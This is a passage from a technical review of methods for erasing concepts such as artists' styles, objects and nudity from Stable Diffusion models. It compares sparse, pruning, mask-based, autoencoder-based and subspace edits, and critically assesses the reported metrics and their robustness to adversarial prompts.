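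$$\theta^{(k+1)}=W^{(k)}+\frac{t_k-1}{t_{k+1}}\big(W^{(k)}-W^{(k-1)}\big),\qquad t_{k+1}=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4t_k^2}}{2}$$

With $t$ starting at 1, the fraction is 0 after the first iteration, 0.28 after the second and 0.43 after the third, and it approaches 1 with more iterations. The upper bound on the remaining error after $k$ iterations is proportional to $1/k^2$, compared with $1/k$ for ISTA.

In the two-weight example, $L=4$ and $\gamma=0.25$. The first gradient step takes $(1,\,0.2)$ to $(0.6,\,0.2)$, and shrinking both weights by $0.5\times0.25=0.125$ gives $(0.475,\,0.075)$. The first weight has reached its final value. The second drops to 0.0125 on the next iteration and to exactly zero on the one after. It takes longer because the loss curves less in its direction but the step size is the same for both weights. In a whole matrix, long concept embeddings likewise raise $L$, so weights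 that the concepts hardly affect approach their final values slowly.

Novello and Tonello run 1,000 iterations unless they state otherwise. The share of weights set to zero levels off much earlier, but when they stopped there, the model scored poorly on Monet and Dalí, whom the edit was supposed to preserve. The later iterations adjust the remaining nonzero weights to restore performance on both artists. The procedure takes less than 15 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and less than two minutes on SDXL, though UCE is faster. Concept Ablation, the training method introduced in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, takes 17 minutes on SDXL with the same hardware.

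Novello and Tonello call SPACE a closed-form method because each iteration has a formula, although there is no formula for the final matrix. The loss has a single minimum, so the loop reaches the same result whatever path it takes, provided it runs long enough.

### How much of the edit depends on the target?

Setting the slope of $\mathcal{J}$ to zero and rearranging gives a description of the final matrix:

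$$W=\mathcal{T}_{\lambda/2\lambda_2}\Big(W^{\circ}-\frac{1}{\lambda_2}G\Big),\qquad G=\sum_{c\in E}(Wc-W^{\circ}c^*)c^T+\lambda_1\sum_{p\in P}(W-W^{\circ})pp^T$$

Novello and Tonello don't write the solution in this form, but it follows directly from their objective. The equation can't replace the loop because $G$ depends on $W$. It does separate the edit into a correction that depends on the concepts, whose rank is at most the number of embeddings on the two lists, and a uniform shrinkage of every entry.

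If there are no target or preserved concepts, $G$ is zero and only the shrinkage remains. Every weight moves towards zero by $\lambda/(2\lambda_2)$, and weights with a magnitude below this become zero. In the two-weight example, shrinkage alone lowers the target's output from 1 to 0.75, although the edit contains no information about the target. With the settings used for artists on SDXL, $\lambda=0.0225$ and $\lambda_2=1$, the cut-off is 0.01125. The preprint doesn't report how many of SDXL's original weights are below this cut-off, which would show roughly how much of the sparsity is unrelated to Van Gogh.

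Uniform shrinkage would weaken the prompt's overall influence. Smaller keys tend to bring the scores $qk^T$ closer together, so softmax spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and smaller values reduce what each token contributes. Shrinkage might therefore remove some of Van Gogh's style whichever concept the edit targets.

Two experiments in the preprint address whether sparsity causes the erasure, but neither settles it. In one, Novello and Tonello ran 1,000 iterations with $\lambda=0$, and the images looked much like UCE's. They conclude that sparsity, not iteration, erases the style. But this result was almost certain in advance, because with $\lambda=0$ the loop minimises the UCE loss, whose only minimum is UCE's solution. In the other, they increased the weight of UCE's erasure term, and the images degraded before the style disappeared cleanly. They don't report a run with the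 penalty on and either no target or an unrelated one, which would separate targeted erasure from the effect of shrinking the weights in general.

The results for Monet offer a partial substitute. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.0225, Monet's CLIP score fell from 33.67 to 31.88 when only Van Gogh was a target, and to 29.48 when Monet was also a target. The concept terms therefore have an effect, but over 40% of the total fall occurred when Monet was not a target. When Van Gogh was the only target, Picasso's score fell by more than Van Gogh's did, which is harder to reconcile with a precise edit.

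The distribution of the zeros is also ambiguous. After the edit to erase Van Gogh from SDXL, the U-Net's middle block was about ten percentage points sparser than the others, and Novello and Tonello point out that this block handles the most abstract image information. But it was also the sparsest block after they erased nudity from Juggernaut-XL, a variant of SDXL. Since the cut-off is the same for every matrix, the middle block may have had smaller weights before the edit.

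### Van Gogh's style on SDXL

For the main style test, Novello and Tonello replaced "Van Gogh" with "art" and averaged the results over three random seeds. Unedited SDXL had a CLIP score of 33.81 for Van Gogh, which UCE lowered only to 33.56 and SPACE lowered to 30.00. CLIP accuracy fell from 100% to 86% with UCE and to 72% with SPACE. UCE hardly changed the images, whose KID from the original model's was 0.005, compared with 0.057 for SPACE.

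SPACE's lead over methods that aren't closed-form is smaller. Concept Ablation reached a CLIP score of 31.29 and an accuracy of 76%. SAFREE, which steers generation without changing the weights, reached 31.81 and 78%.

An accuracy of 72% means that nearly three in four images were closer to "Van Gogh" than to "art". Some of those images may have shown little of either, but the figure is hardly evidence of complete removal. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso together, with the same $\lambda$, Van Gogh's accuracy fell to 54% and his CLIP score to 28.76. Erasing Monet and Picasso may have removed features that they share with Van Gogh.

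RECE, which makes a dense edit, came close to SPACE on Van Gogh when Monet was also a target, but it did less well on Monet. Its CLIP score there was 30.97 and its accuracy was 86%, compared with 29.48 and 74% for SPACE. The sparse edit was stronger in this test, though the gap between SPACE and RECE is much smaller than the gap between SPACE and UCE.

Objects and celebrities often don't need the penalty. Novello and Tonello hypothesize that this is because a face or an object occupies a definite part of the picture, whereas a style is spread across it through colour, tone and brushwork, and nudity depends heavily on context. This would also fit an edit that works partly by weakening the text's influence, if diffuse features fade before a clearly named object does.

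### Nudity on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Novello and Tonello used SDXL to generate images from the 142 I2P prompts related to nudity and counted those that NudeNet flagged. The detector's categories include exposed feet, bellies and armpits, so the count overstates how many images show nudity in the ordinary sense. The table groups the body parts by whether exposing them would ordinarily count as nudity.

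| Method on SDXL | Images flagged | Breasts, genitals or buttocks detected | Bellies, armpits or feet detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61 | 36 | 68 |
| SPEED | 51 | 26 | 61 |
| UCE | 37 | 18 | 36 |
| RECE | 23 | 12 | 22 |
| SAFREE | 22 | 8 | 20 |
| SPACE | 16 | 5 | 17 |

SPACE ranks first on either count. Only five of its 22 detections were of breasts, genitals or buttocks, and two of those five were male chests, so most of its 16 flagged images must have been flagged for something milder. It leads SAFREE by only six images out of 142, so another set of prompts might reverse their order.

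On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Novello and Tonello tested two penalty strengths, both much weaker than on SDXL. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity. Scissorhands is a training method that selects weights by their sensitivity.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA, explicit | MMA, adversarial | MMA, dictionary words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
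| Unedited | 66.9 | 98.2 | 55.3 | 71.6 | 60.1 |
| UCE | 39.4 | 65.3 | 46.0 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 21.8 | 32.3 | 12.8 | 21.7 | 15.8 |
| Scissorhands | 23.9 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| RECE | 17.6 | 17.9 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 13.7 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.006$ | 21.1 | 27.7 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.008$ | 2.8 | 24.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

Both settings of SPACE do far better than UCE on every set of prompts, even though this model's matrices are small. This counts against the idea that the penalty helps mainly by overcoming redundancy in very large matrices. At the weaker setting, SPACE does no training on images and still performs about as well as Scissorhands.

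SPACE's results are generally strong except on Ring-A-Bell, where RECE produced nudity on 17.9% of prompts and the stronger SPACE edit on 24.5%. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.006 to 0.008 cut the I2P count from about 30 images to four but barely changed the Ring-A-Bell rate. RECE may do better because it searches for embeddings that still evoke the concept. Novello and Tonello conclude that sparsity significantly improves robustness against adversarial prompts. The comparison with UCE supports this, but RECE's result shows that a dense edit can be at least as robust on one standard test.

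We can't tell from these rates whether SPACE erased nudity or damaged the model so badly that the detector had nothing to find. Alongside these rates, Novello and Tonello give no numerical measure of how well SDXL or Stable Diffusion 1.5 preserved other concepts. They show coherent sample images from SDXL and report a KID for Juggernaut-XL.

### Tuning, wording and independent checks

Novello and Tonello chose $\lambda$ by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the one that worked best. On SDXL, they used 0.0225 for artists and 0.021 for nudity. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing $\lambda$, so the reported figures may come from a value that happened to suit the test. On Juggernaut-XL, the number of flagged images ranged from 19 to 51 depending on $\lambda$, compared with 55 for UCE.

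SPACE and UCE were also given different target wording in the nudity comparison on the larger models. For SDXL, Novello and Tonello gave SPACE the target "nude woman" and the anchor "woman with clothes", and for Juggernaut-XL the target "naked" with the same anchor. UCE kept the standard target "nudity" because it did worse with the other wording. Giving each method its best prompt fairly compares what they can achieve, but it can't isolate the effect of sparsity. The style tests are better evidence of that effect because they used identical targets and anchors for all methods.

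Nobody appears to have repeated the SPACE experiments as of October 2026. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) includes SPACE in its comparison on the 142 I2P prompts, but Lei and Yao copied the SPACE figures from the preprint. They ran unedited SDXL themselves and found 59 flagged images, close to the 61 that Novello and Tonello reported. Their own method, which suppresses selected features inside the U-Net during generation without changing the weights, produced one flagged image, of a bare foot.

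*PEAK* (2026) gives the RECE figure on Ring-A-Bell some outside support, reporting an almost identical average of 17.89%, though on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gong and colleagues had measured a lower rate for RECE, and a rate for UCE about half the one in the SPACE preprint, so these numbers depend heavily on the test set-up. *PEAK* also reports 0.70% for AdvUn, an adversarially trained method that Novello and Tonello left out of their comparison. AdvUn lowers general quality, with a CLIP score of 23.96 on COCO captions, compared with 26.14 for RECE and 26.63 for the unedited model.

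Novello and Tonello gave reviewers their code and promised to publish it once the paper was accepted. In October, Lei and Yao still cited SPACE as a preprint.

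## How can the few weights tied to a concept be found and changed?

SPACE applies the same penalty to every weight, whatever the concept. Another family of methods first estimates how much each weight contributes to the target concept, then changes only the weights with the highest scores. The change is sparse, but most of the model's weights stay nonzero, even when the edit sets every selected weight to zero.

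### ConceptPrune: scoring weights with paired prompts

Pruning means setting weights to zero, usually to make a network smaller. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, used it to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They edited the feed-forward layers, not cross-attention. A feed-forward layer takes the image features $z$ at one position of the latent and transforms them in two stages:

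$$h=\sigma(W_1z),\qquad \text{output}=W_2h$$

Here $\sigma$ is a non-linear function and $h$ is a vector of hidden activations. The U-Net has 16 of these layers, and ConceptPrune changes only the second matrix, $W_2$, in each. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and run both from the same starting noise.
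2. At each denoising step, give every entry of $W_2$ the score $S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|h_j\|_2$, where the norm measures the size of hidden activation $j$ over all prompts and positions. Compute one set of scores for the prompts with the concept and another for the reference prompts.
3. In each row of the matrix, select the top $k$% of scores for the prompts with the concept.
4. Discard any selected weight whose score is no higher with the concept than without it.
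5. Combine the selections from roughly the first ten of 50 denoising steps, and set every weight in the combined selection to zero.

The score in step 2 comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores because losing them harms the model least, whereas ConceptPrune removes some of the weights with the highest scores. Chavhan and colleagues call the weights that pass both tests "skilled neurons", although each is a single connection rather than a whole unit.

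Take one row with four weights, and let $k$ be 50%:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Input norm, "a cat in Van Gogh style" | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Input norm, "a cat" | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Score with the style | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Score without the style | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.1 |

Weights 1 and 2 have the highest scores when the prompt includes the style. Weight 1 scores even higher with the reference prompt for a plain cat, so ConceptPrune sets only weight 2 to zero. Weight 3 is the largest of the four, but its input is too small for it to be selected.

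The comparison in step 4 uses the same $|W_{ij}|$ in both scores, so it only tests whether hidden activation $j$ is larger with the concept than without it. An activation that is 1% larger passes, just like one that is three times larger. If the target is one breed of dog and the reference prompts contain no dogs, activations that respond to every breed can also pass.

In the conference version of the work, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025) report that they chose $W_2$ because pruning it erased concepts better than pruning $W_1$ or the query, key and value matrices of cross-attention. For each concept, they tried values of $k$ between 0.5% and 5% and kept the one that best balanced erasure and preservation. The method needs no training, only a run of the model on each prompt.

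Text reaches the feed-forward layers only indirectly, so pruning there, like ESD-u's edit, can affect nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

According to Chavhan and colleagues, the selected entries make up less than 3% of the feed-forward weights considered for pruning, and about 0.12% of the whole model. They define this share on the mask for a single denoising step, but the edit removes every weight selected at any of the early steps, so it could change a larger share.

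### What ConceptPrune achieved, and what later tests found

ConceptPrune's results were strong for 2024. On the full I2P set, it cut the number of images with nudity by 94%, from 796 to 47, compared with cuts of 88% for ESD and 86% for UCE. For five artists, it lowered the average CLIP score between images and prompts from 42.1 to 26.9, while UCE lowered it to 32.8.

The artist edits somewhat reduced general quality. FID on COCO captions rose from 14.5 to 16.9, and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 29.9. UCE had an FID of 15.7 and left the CLIP score unchanged. These figures cover only the artist edits, not the nudity edit.

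For objects, Chavhan and colleagues used Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. A classifier's average accuracy was 1.8% on the erased class and 80.4% on the other nine, about the same as for UCE. But erasing "English springer" also removed a few related dog breeds. The average doesn't reflect this loss because Imagenette contains no other dogs.

ConceptPrune erases several objects by combining their masks. Chavhan and colleagues say that it then retains other concepts better than UCE does, but the evidence is mixed. Its FID was slightly better, at 17.5 against 17.7, but its CLIP score was worse, at 29.9 against 31.0. The researchers also warn that erasing a very large number of objects may degrade images in general.

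*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results for ConceptPrune. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it removed churches from only 28% of the images that should no longer contain them, and parachutes from 26%. On SDXL, it removed nudity from every image, but the FID between the edited and original models on unrelated prompts was 258.8, compared with 45.7 for Xiahou and colleagues' own method. An FID of 258.8 suggests that pruning had badly damaged the model. Xiahou and colleagues were proposing a competitor and may not have found the best $k$ for each model, but the results at least show that ConceptPrune doesn't transfer easily.

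### Training a mask instead of computing a score

In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) studied why ESD fails under attack. They compared the original model with one edited by ESD and identified the channels whose activity had fallen most. Adversarial prompts changed the activity of these "concept neurons" more than that of other channels. The prompts could also reactivate them, because ESD had reduced their activity for ordinary prompts but left the necessary connections in place. They therefore chose to prune connections, since a weight of zero passes nothing on, whatever the prompt.

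They find the connections by training a mask. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $M$ a table of zeros and ones. The aim is to choose the mask that minimises an existing erasure loss:

$$\min_M\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta\odot M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. Gradient descent can't work directly with zeros and ones, so each entry starts as a soft value:

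$$M=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10m}}$$

The trainable number $m$ starts at 1, which makes the mask 0.99995 and leaves the model almost unchanged. After training, the mask is set to zero wherever $m$ has fallen below zero and to one everywhere else, so each weight either becomes zero or keeps its original value. P-ESD, the version that uses ESD's loss, trains for 250 steps. That loss has no term for preserving other concepts, so their protection depends on how few weights the mask removes.

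To remove nudity, P-ESD pruned 0.0012% of the weights, or roughly 10,000 if that share refers to the whole U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is about a hundredth of the share Chavhan and colleagues give for ConceptPrune. Like ESD, P-ESD changes weights inside cross-attention to remove styles and outside it to remove nudity and objects. When Yang and colleagues erased a style, most of the pruned weights were in the value matrices.

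The nudity edit reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P from 817 to 19, while ordinary ESD reduced them to 122. These are counts of body parts, so they can't be compared directly with ConceptPrune's counts of images. FID on COCO captions improved slightly, from 14.64 to 13.60. Under the UnlearnDiff attack, P-ESD kept nudity absent for 86% of test prompts and ESD for 40%.

The gain was smaller for objects. Under the UnlearnDiff attack, "church" stayed erased for 64% of prompts with P-ESD, 58% with ESD and 74% with UCE, which makes a dense edit. Training the mask usually made ESD more robust, but it didn't make sparse edits more robust than dense ones in general.

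Yang and colleagues also tried pruning whole channels by removing the most strongly affected concept neuron in each layer, and FID on COCO captions rose to 17.31. Their explanation is that one channel serves several concepts, so removing it harms all of them. Single connections can be more specific. A later section considers whether the pruned connections are where the model stores the concept.

Yang and colleagues also pruned 10% of the model's weights by magnitude, without regard to the concept, either before or after applying ESD. Both variants erased nudity better than ESD alone, on ordinary and adversarial prompts, though neither did as well as P-ESD. Some of the benefit therefore came from sparsity of any kind, which makes it more plausible that SPACE also owes part of its effect to shrinking the weights in general.

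### Masks from gradients

Using gradients to find the weights takes less computation than training a mask. The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight measures how quickly the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. SalUn (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) computes gradients on examples of the target concept, then fine-tunes the weights whose gradients exceed a threshold. Scissorhands (Wu and Harandi) scores connections by their sensitivity, which is how strongly the loss responds when a connection changes.

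Both methods need training and can select weights anywhere in the U-Net, so Chavhan and colleagues list them among the methods that train the full denoiser. The share of weights that change depends on where the experimenter sets the threshold, so that share is weak evidence of how compact the concept is.

Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, combine a gradient mask with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the original matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$. SPARE multiplies this product by a mask $M$ that has ones only where the gradient on the target concept is large:

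$$\text{output}=Wx+\big((BA)\odot M\big)x$$

The mask makes the change sparse, but the masked change is usually no longer low-rank. Training aims to match the edited model's noise estimate for the target to the original model's estimate for an anchor, while keeping the estimates for preserved concepts the same.

Mola and colleagues tested SPARE on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark in which every image has both a style label and an object label. The results for removing styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with those of four earlier methods, are:

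| Method | Target style absent | Other styles kept | Objects kept | FID, styles and objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 182.0 |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 65.6 |
| Scissorhands | 95.8% | 80.4% | 43.3% | 119.3 |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 61.1 |
| SPARE | 99.96% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 54.4 |

SalUn and Scissorhands both select weights before changing them, yet they differ greatly in how much they damage objects, so selection alone doesn't guarantee preservation. SPARE has the best scores in the table, but they come from a run with the mask switched off, so they are evidence for its training objective and low-rank adapters, not for sparsity.

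For a direct test of the mask, Mola and colleagues erased ten styles and ten objects with and without a mask that excluded half of the adapters' changes. The averages hardly differed:

- For styles, the target was absent from 100% of images with the mask and 98.4% without it, and the classifier recognised other styles in 98.0% of cases either way.
- For objects, the corresponding rates of absence were 95.2% and 94.8%, and other objects were recognisable in 94.7% and 94.6% of cases.

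Results for individual concepts varied much more. The mask raised the rate of absence from 68% to 86% for butterflies but lowered it from 100% to 82% for architecture. Only one model of each kind was trained per concept, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

Mola and colleagues expected the mask to matter more when there is little suitable data on preserved concepts, because training then does less to preserve them. They tested this by erasing styles with photographs of objects as the only preserved examples. Other styles survived in 92.4% of cases with the mask and 92.0% without it. When the preservation loss was given almost no weight, the figures were 89.9% with the mask and 89.8% without it. These results give little evidence that a half-sized mask protects other concepts.

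They suspect that the mask includes weights that similar styles also need, because it measures importance only for the target. They propose checking the selection against the concepts to be preserved, which ConceptPrune already does roughly with its reference prompts.

The choice of anchor seems to matter far more. In a separate experiment, Mola and colleagues replaced "gas pump" with each of the other nine Imagenette classes. After 500 training steps, none of the images showed a gas pump when the anchor was "truck", but 42% did when it was "chain saw". Measured by FID, trucks were the class most similar to gas pumps and chain saws were the least similar.

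ConceptPrune builds its mask from the early denoising steps, which may suit some concepts better than others. Mola and colleagues switched prompts while an image was forming. Changing "green apple" to "red apple" after five steps had no effect on the colour, but changing "fox" to "dog" halfway through still produced a dog.

### Sparse autoencoders: looking for features instead of weights

All these methods face the problem that one part of a network usually has several functions. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts. Removing such a neuron, or the weights attached to it, affects all of those concepts.

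A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate the jobs. It takes a vector of activations $x$ from the model, converts it into a list of features $f$, and reconstructs the original vector from that list:

$$f=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_1)+b_2\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_1$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most features at zero for any given input. Each feature corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so the autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of a few directions. Ideally, each direction stands for something recognisable, such as nakedness or a cartoon style.

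"Sparse" here describes the features that are active for a particular input, not the number of weights in the diffusion model or the number that an edit changes.

Xiahou and colleagues use four public autoencoders that other researchers trained on SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one to four steps. Each autoencoder describes what one block of the U-Net adds to the image features. According to the earlier analysis they rely on, one of the blocks mainly controls composition and another mainly controls colour and style.

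A simple way to erase a concept, used by SAEUron, is to attach an autoencoder to the model and suppress the relevant features during generation. In tests by Xiahou and colleagues, the extra computation made SDXL-Turbo 73% slower. Anyone with the model's files could also detach the autoencoder. Xiahou and colleagues therefore wanted to put the same correction into the weights.

### Concept Acupuncturist: a few features, 350 million weights

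Concept Acupuncturist starts with 50 prompts that contain the target and others that don't. For each feature $j$ in a block, it computes

$$s_j=\frac{\mu_j}{\sum_k\mu_k}-\frac{\mu'_j}{\sum_k\mu'_k}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the feature's average activation with the concept and $\mu'_j$ its average without it. A high score means that the feature accounts for a larger share of the block's activity when the concept is present. Unlike ConceptPrune's reference test, this score takes account of the size of the difference.

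The method chooses the block that contains the highest-scoring feature and keeps the features in that block that score at least a fifth as high. On SDXL-Turbo, this left two features for nudity, two for Van Gogh, eight for "church" and nine for "parachute". Suppressing a single feature removed nudity from sample images, but suppressing any single feature did not remove a church. Xiahou and colleagues suggest that this is because separate features represent distinct parts of a church, such as spires and walls.

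To remove nudity, the method then multiplies the strongest feature by −8 and the others by smaller negative factors in proportion to their scores. The autoencoder turns the altered features back into an output for the block. Fine-tuning then adjusts the block's weights to produce this corrected output when the concept is present and the original output when it isn't. The training uses stored inputs and outputs of that block, so it doesn't have to generate images. It takes less than three minutes, and the autoencoder is no longer needed afterwards.

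Although the selection is extremely sparse, fine-tuning updates the whole block, which has about 350 million weights, or 13.64% of the U-Net. UCE changes slightly fewer weights, even though it edits every key and value matrix in the model. The block is so large because it contains much more than key and value matrices. The training also doesn't restrict the change to a low rank.

Xiahou and colleagues compared the methods on SDXL-Turbo with four denoising steps. In the table, the rate of absence and the FID are averages over nudity, Van Gogh, "church" and "parachute". The FID compares the edited model with the original on prompts that don't contain the target concept.

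| Method | U-Net weights changed | Target absent | FID on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None | 5.5% | Not applicable |
| ESD | 21.25% | 28.2% | 37.5 |
| UCE | 13.27% | 31.7% | 25.0 |
| ConceptPrune | 0.25% | 45.0% | 37.4 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 13.64% | 69.1% | 30.5 |

The share of weights a method changes does not predict how well it removes a concept or how much it damages the model. ConceptPrune changed about one fiftieth as many weights as UCE but had a considerably higher FID. Evidently, setting a few influential weights to zero can disturb a model more than making small adjustments to hundreds of millions. Concept Acupuncturist and UCE changed almost the same number of weights, but Concept Acupuncturist removed the target more than twice as often.

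Its results also depended heavily on the concept. Nudity was absent from 97.6% of images, but parachutes were absent from only 46%, and scraps of parachute fabric sometimes remained. On some prompts the edit removed the whole person along with the nudity. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of an anchor, since the method suppresses features without specifying what should replace them.

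ConceptPrune was more robust than Concept Acupuncturist against adversarial prompts for nudity. Prompts from the MMA set produced nudity 6.3% of the time with ConceptPrune and 16.6% with Concept Acupuncturist. For prompts generated by UnlearnDiff, the rates were 1.4% and 6.0%. Much like Yang and colleagues two years earlier, Xiahou and colleagues attribute this robustness to the direct removal of weights. But they took the UnlearnDiff prompts from an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and given ConceptPrune's higher FID, general damage to the model may also have helped keep the rates low.

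## How can a concept be removed through a low-dimensional subspace?

A subspace edit selects directions, either among the text embeddings or among the keys and values, and tries to stop the model from responding to them. It may alter every weight in a matrix, whereas a mask selects individual weights. UCE's change has low rank, since it acts on no more directions than there are erased embeddings, but those directions come from a few words that the editor chose. The methods below instead try to estimate which directions the concept occupies.

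### Why one embedding may not cover a concept

A text encoder produces only certain embeddings, but the cross-attention layers accept any vector, and very different vectors can produce the same image content. In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) measured how different these vectors can be using textual inversion, which learns an embedding for a concept from example images instead of looking up its name.

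For each of five concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they collected embeddings from the later part of this training that all produced the concept. Erasing one with Concept Ablation erased the others too. The others' cosine similarity to the erased embedding was between 0.6 and 1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But a new embedding learned on the edited model brought the concept back, and its similarity to the earlier ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

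Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat a concept as a subspace rather than a point. They hypothesise that erasing that subspace also suppresses any embedding whose similarity to it exceeds 0.6.

### Span, projection and orthogonal complement

Suppose each embedding has three numbers, and $u_1=(1,0,0)$ and $u_2=(1,1,0)$ both produce the target. Their span is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them, which here are those of the form $(a,b,0)$. The orthogonal complement is the set of all vectors perpendicular to the whole span, which here are those of the form $(0,0,c)$.

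Any vector is the sum of one part in the span, called its projection, and one part in the complement. If the columns of $U$ are $u_1$ and $u_2$, the matrix that gives the projection is

$$P=U(U^TU)^{-1}U^T$$

In this example, $P$ keeps the first two numbers and sets the third to zero.

A variant of the target, $x=(1,2,2)$, has a cosine similarity of $1/3$ to $u_1$, so by the 0.6 rule an edit that erases only $u_1$ would miss it. The variant's projection onto the span of both vectors is $(1,2,0)$. Its similarity to that projection is $\sqrt5/3$, or about 0.75, so an edit that erases the whole span would catch it.

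Replacing a weight matrix $W$ with $W(I-P)$ removes the part of the layer's input that lies in the span, so only $(0,0,2)$ remains of the variant. The edit also affects neighbouring concepts. For example, a concept with the embedding $(0,2,1)$ is perpendicular to $u_1$, so removing $u_1$ alone would leave it unchanged. Removing the whole span reduces it to $(0,0,1)$, less than half its original length.

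### Two embeddings or three

To find out how many directions a concept needs, Nguyen and colleagues alternated between erasing a concept and learning a new embedding for it. Once they had three embeddings, the span of those three had an average similarity above 0.6 with the later ones.

They then erased either the first two or the first three embeddings from the original model, using the second stage of STEREO, an earlier method that pushes the model's output away from all the chosen embeddings at once. The CCE attack, which searches for a new embedding, recovered the concept 85.32% of the time from the model with two embeddings erased and 3.21% of the time from the model with three erased. The UnlearnDiff attack, which searches among existing tokens, succeeded only 1.52% of the time against the model with three erased.

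The drop is large enough to be strong evidence that the number of directions matters. But it comes from STEREO's loss, not SuMa's, and Nguyen and colleagues don't compare image quality after erasing two and three embeddings, so we don't know how erasing the third one affected quality.

They also found a single embedding as close as possible to all three. Erasing it suppressed all three but gave no protection against either attack. An edit can therefore suppress every embedding the editor has collected without removing the whole concept.

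### SuMa: mapping one subspace onto another

STEREO resists attacks well but lowers the quality of the model's other images. Its FID on COCO captions is about 27, compared with 17 for the unedited model. SuMa (Subspace Mapping) is designed to avoid this by moving the target concept to a nearby subspace instead of pushing it away.

The reference subspace comes from embeddings taken early in textual inversion, after 50 of 500 steps. At that stage, the embedding for R2D2 still produces a generic robot. These early embeddings are closer to the target than the general word is: 0.64 versus 1.23 for R2D2, and 0.98 versus 1.22 for Grumpy Cat. Using a closer reference should require smaller changes to the weights.

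Let $u_j$ be the target embeddings and $v_j$ the reference embeddings. In each layer, SuMa multiplies the $v_j$ by the key or value matrix $W$ and computes the projection $P_V$ onto the span of the results. It then trains $W$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{sub}}=\sum_j\|Wu_j-P_VWu_j\|^2+\sum_j\|Wv_j-P_VWv_j\|^2$$

added up over all the layers. The first term is zero when the target's keys or values lie entirely within the reference subspace. The second keeps the reference embeddings' own outputs there. Neither term fixes where in the subspace the target should end up, and an output of zero would satisfy the first term as well as a generic robot would.

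SuMa therefore adds the loss from Concept Ablation, which trains the model's noise estimate for the target to match its estimate for a general term such as "cat". With the mapping loss alone, CCE recovered the ten test concepts at rates from 29% for garbage trucks to 76% for Van Gogh, compared with 3% to 19% with both losses. Concept Ablation alone also failed, so robustness depends on combining the two losses. This training does not limit the rank of the weight change, even though the target subspace has only about three dimensions.

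The table gives recovery rates under CCE for edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The classes are English springers, garbage trucks and golf balls, and the characters are Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2D2. The last column gives the range of average FID across the four categories.

| Method | Classes | Celebrities | Van Gogh | Characters | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84% | 91% | 86% | 97% | 17.0 |
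| Concept Ablation | 78% | 87% | 79% | 97% | 18.0–19.3 |
| MACE | 86% | 89% | 84% | 97% | 16.6–17.2 |
| STEREO | 5% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 26.3–28.0 |
| SuMa | 12% | 9% | 5% | 17% | 17.2–22.3 |

SuMa is nearly as robust as STEREO and produces much better images, except for the characters, where its FID rose to 22.3. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the longer training those concepts needed. Most of the difference between the methods would not have shown up with ordinary prompts, because when the prompt named the target, it appeared in at most 7% of MACE's images and at most 4% of SuMa's.

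The results provide less evidence about how SuMa affects neighbouring concepts. Nguyen and colleagues chose narrow targets because they are close to concepts the model should keep, but they measured quality on 5,000 COCO captions, which don't test other dog breeds or cartoon animals. When they used DUO, a method designed to remove nudity, to turn Grumpy Cat into a dog, other cats became dogs too. They report no comparable measurement for SuMa.

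Choosing the reference subspace also involves a compromise. Taking the reference embeddings from step 70 instead of step 50 put them too close to the target, and CCE's success rate rose to 67% for celebrities and 83% for characters. Using the general term as the reference worked almost as well as using learned embeddings. For classes, recovery was 18% with the general term and 12% with learned embeddings. For characters, it was 15% and 17%, respectively. FID differed by about one point at most. Most of the benefit apparently doesn't depend on learning a special reference.

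SuMa is also unsuited to nudity, because the early embeddings already depict it and so provide no safe reference subspace.

### Enlarging the subspace with more reference images

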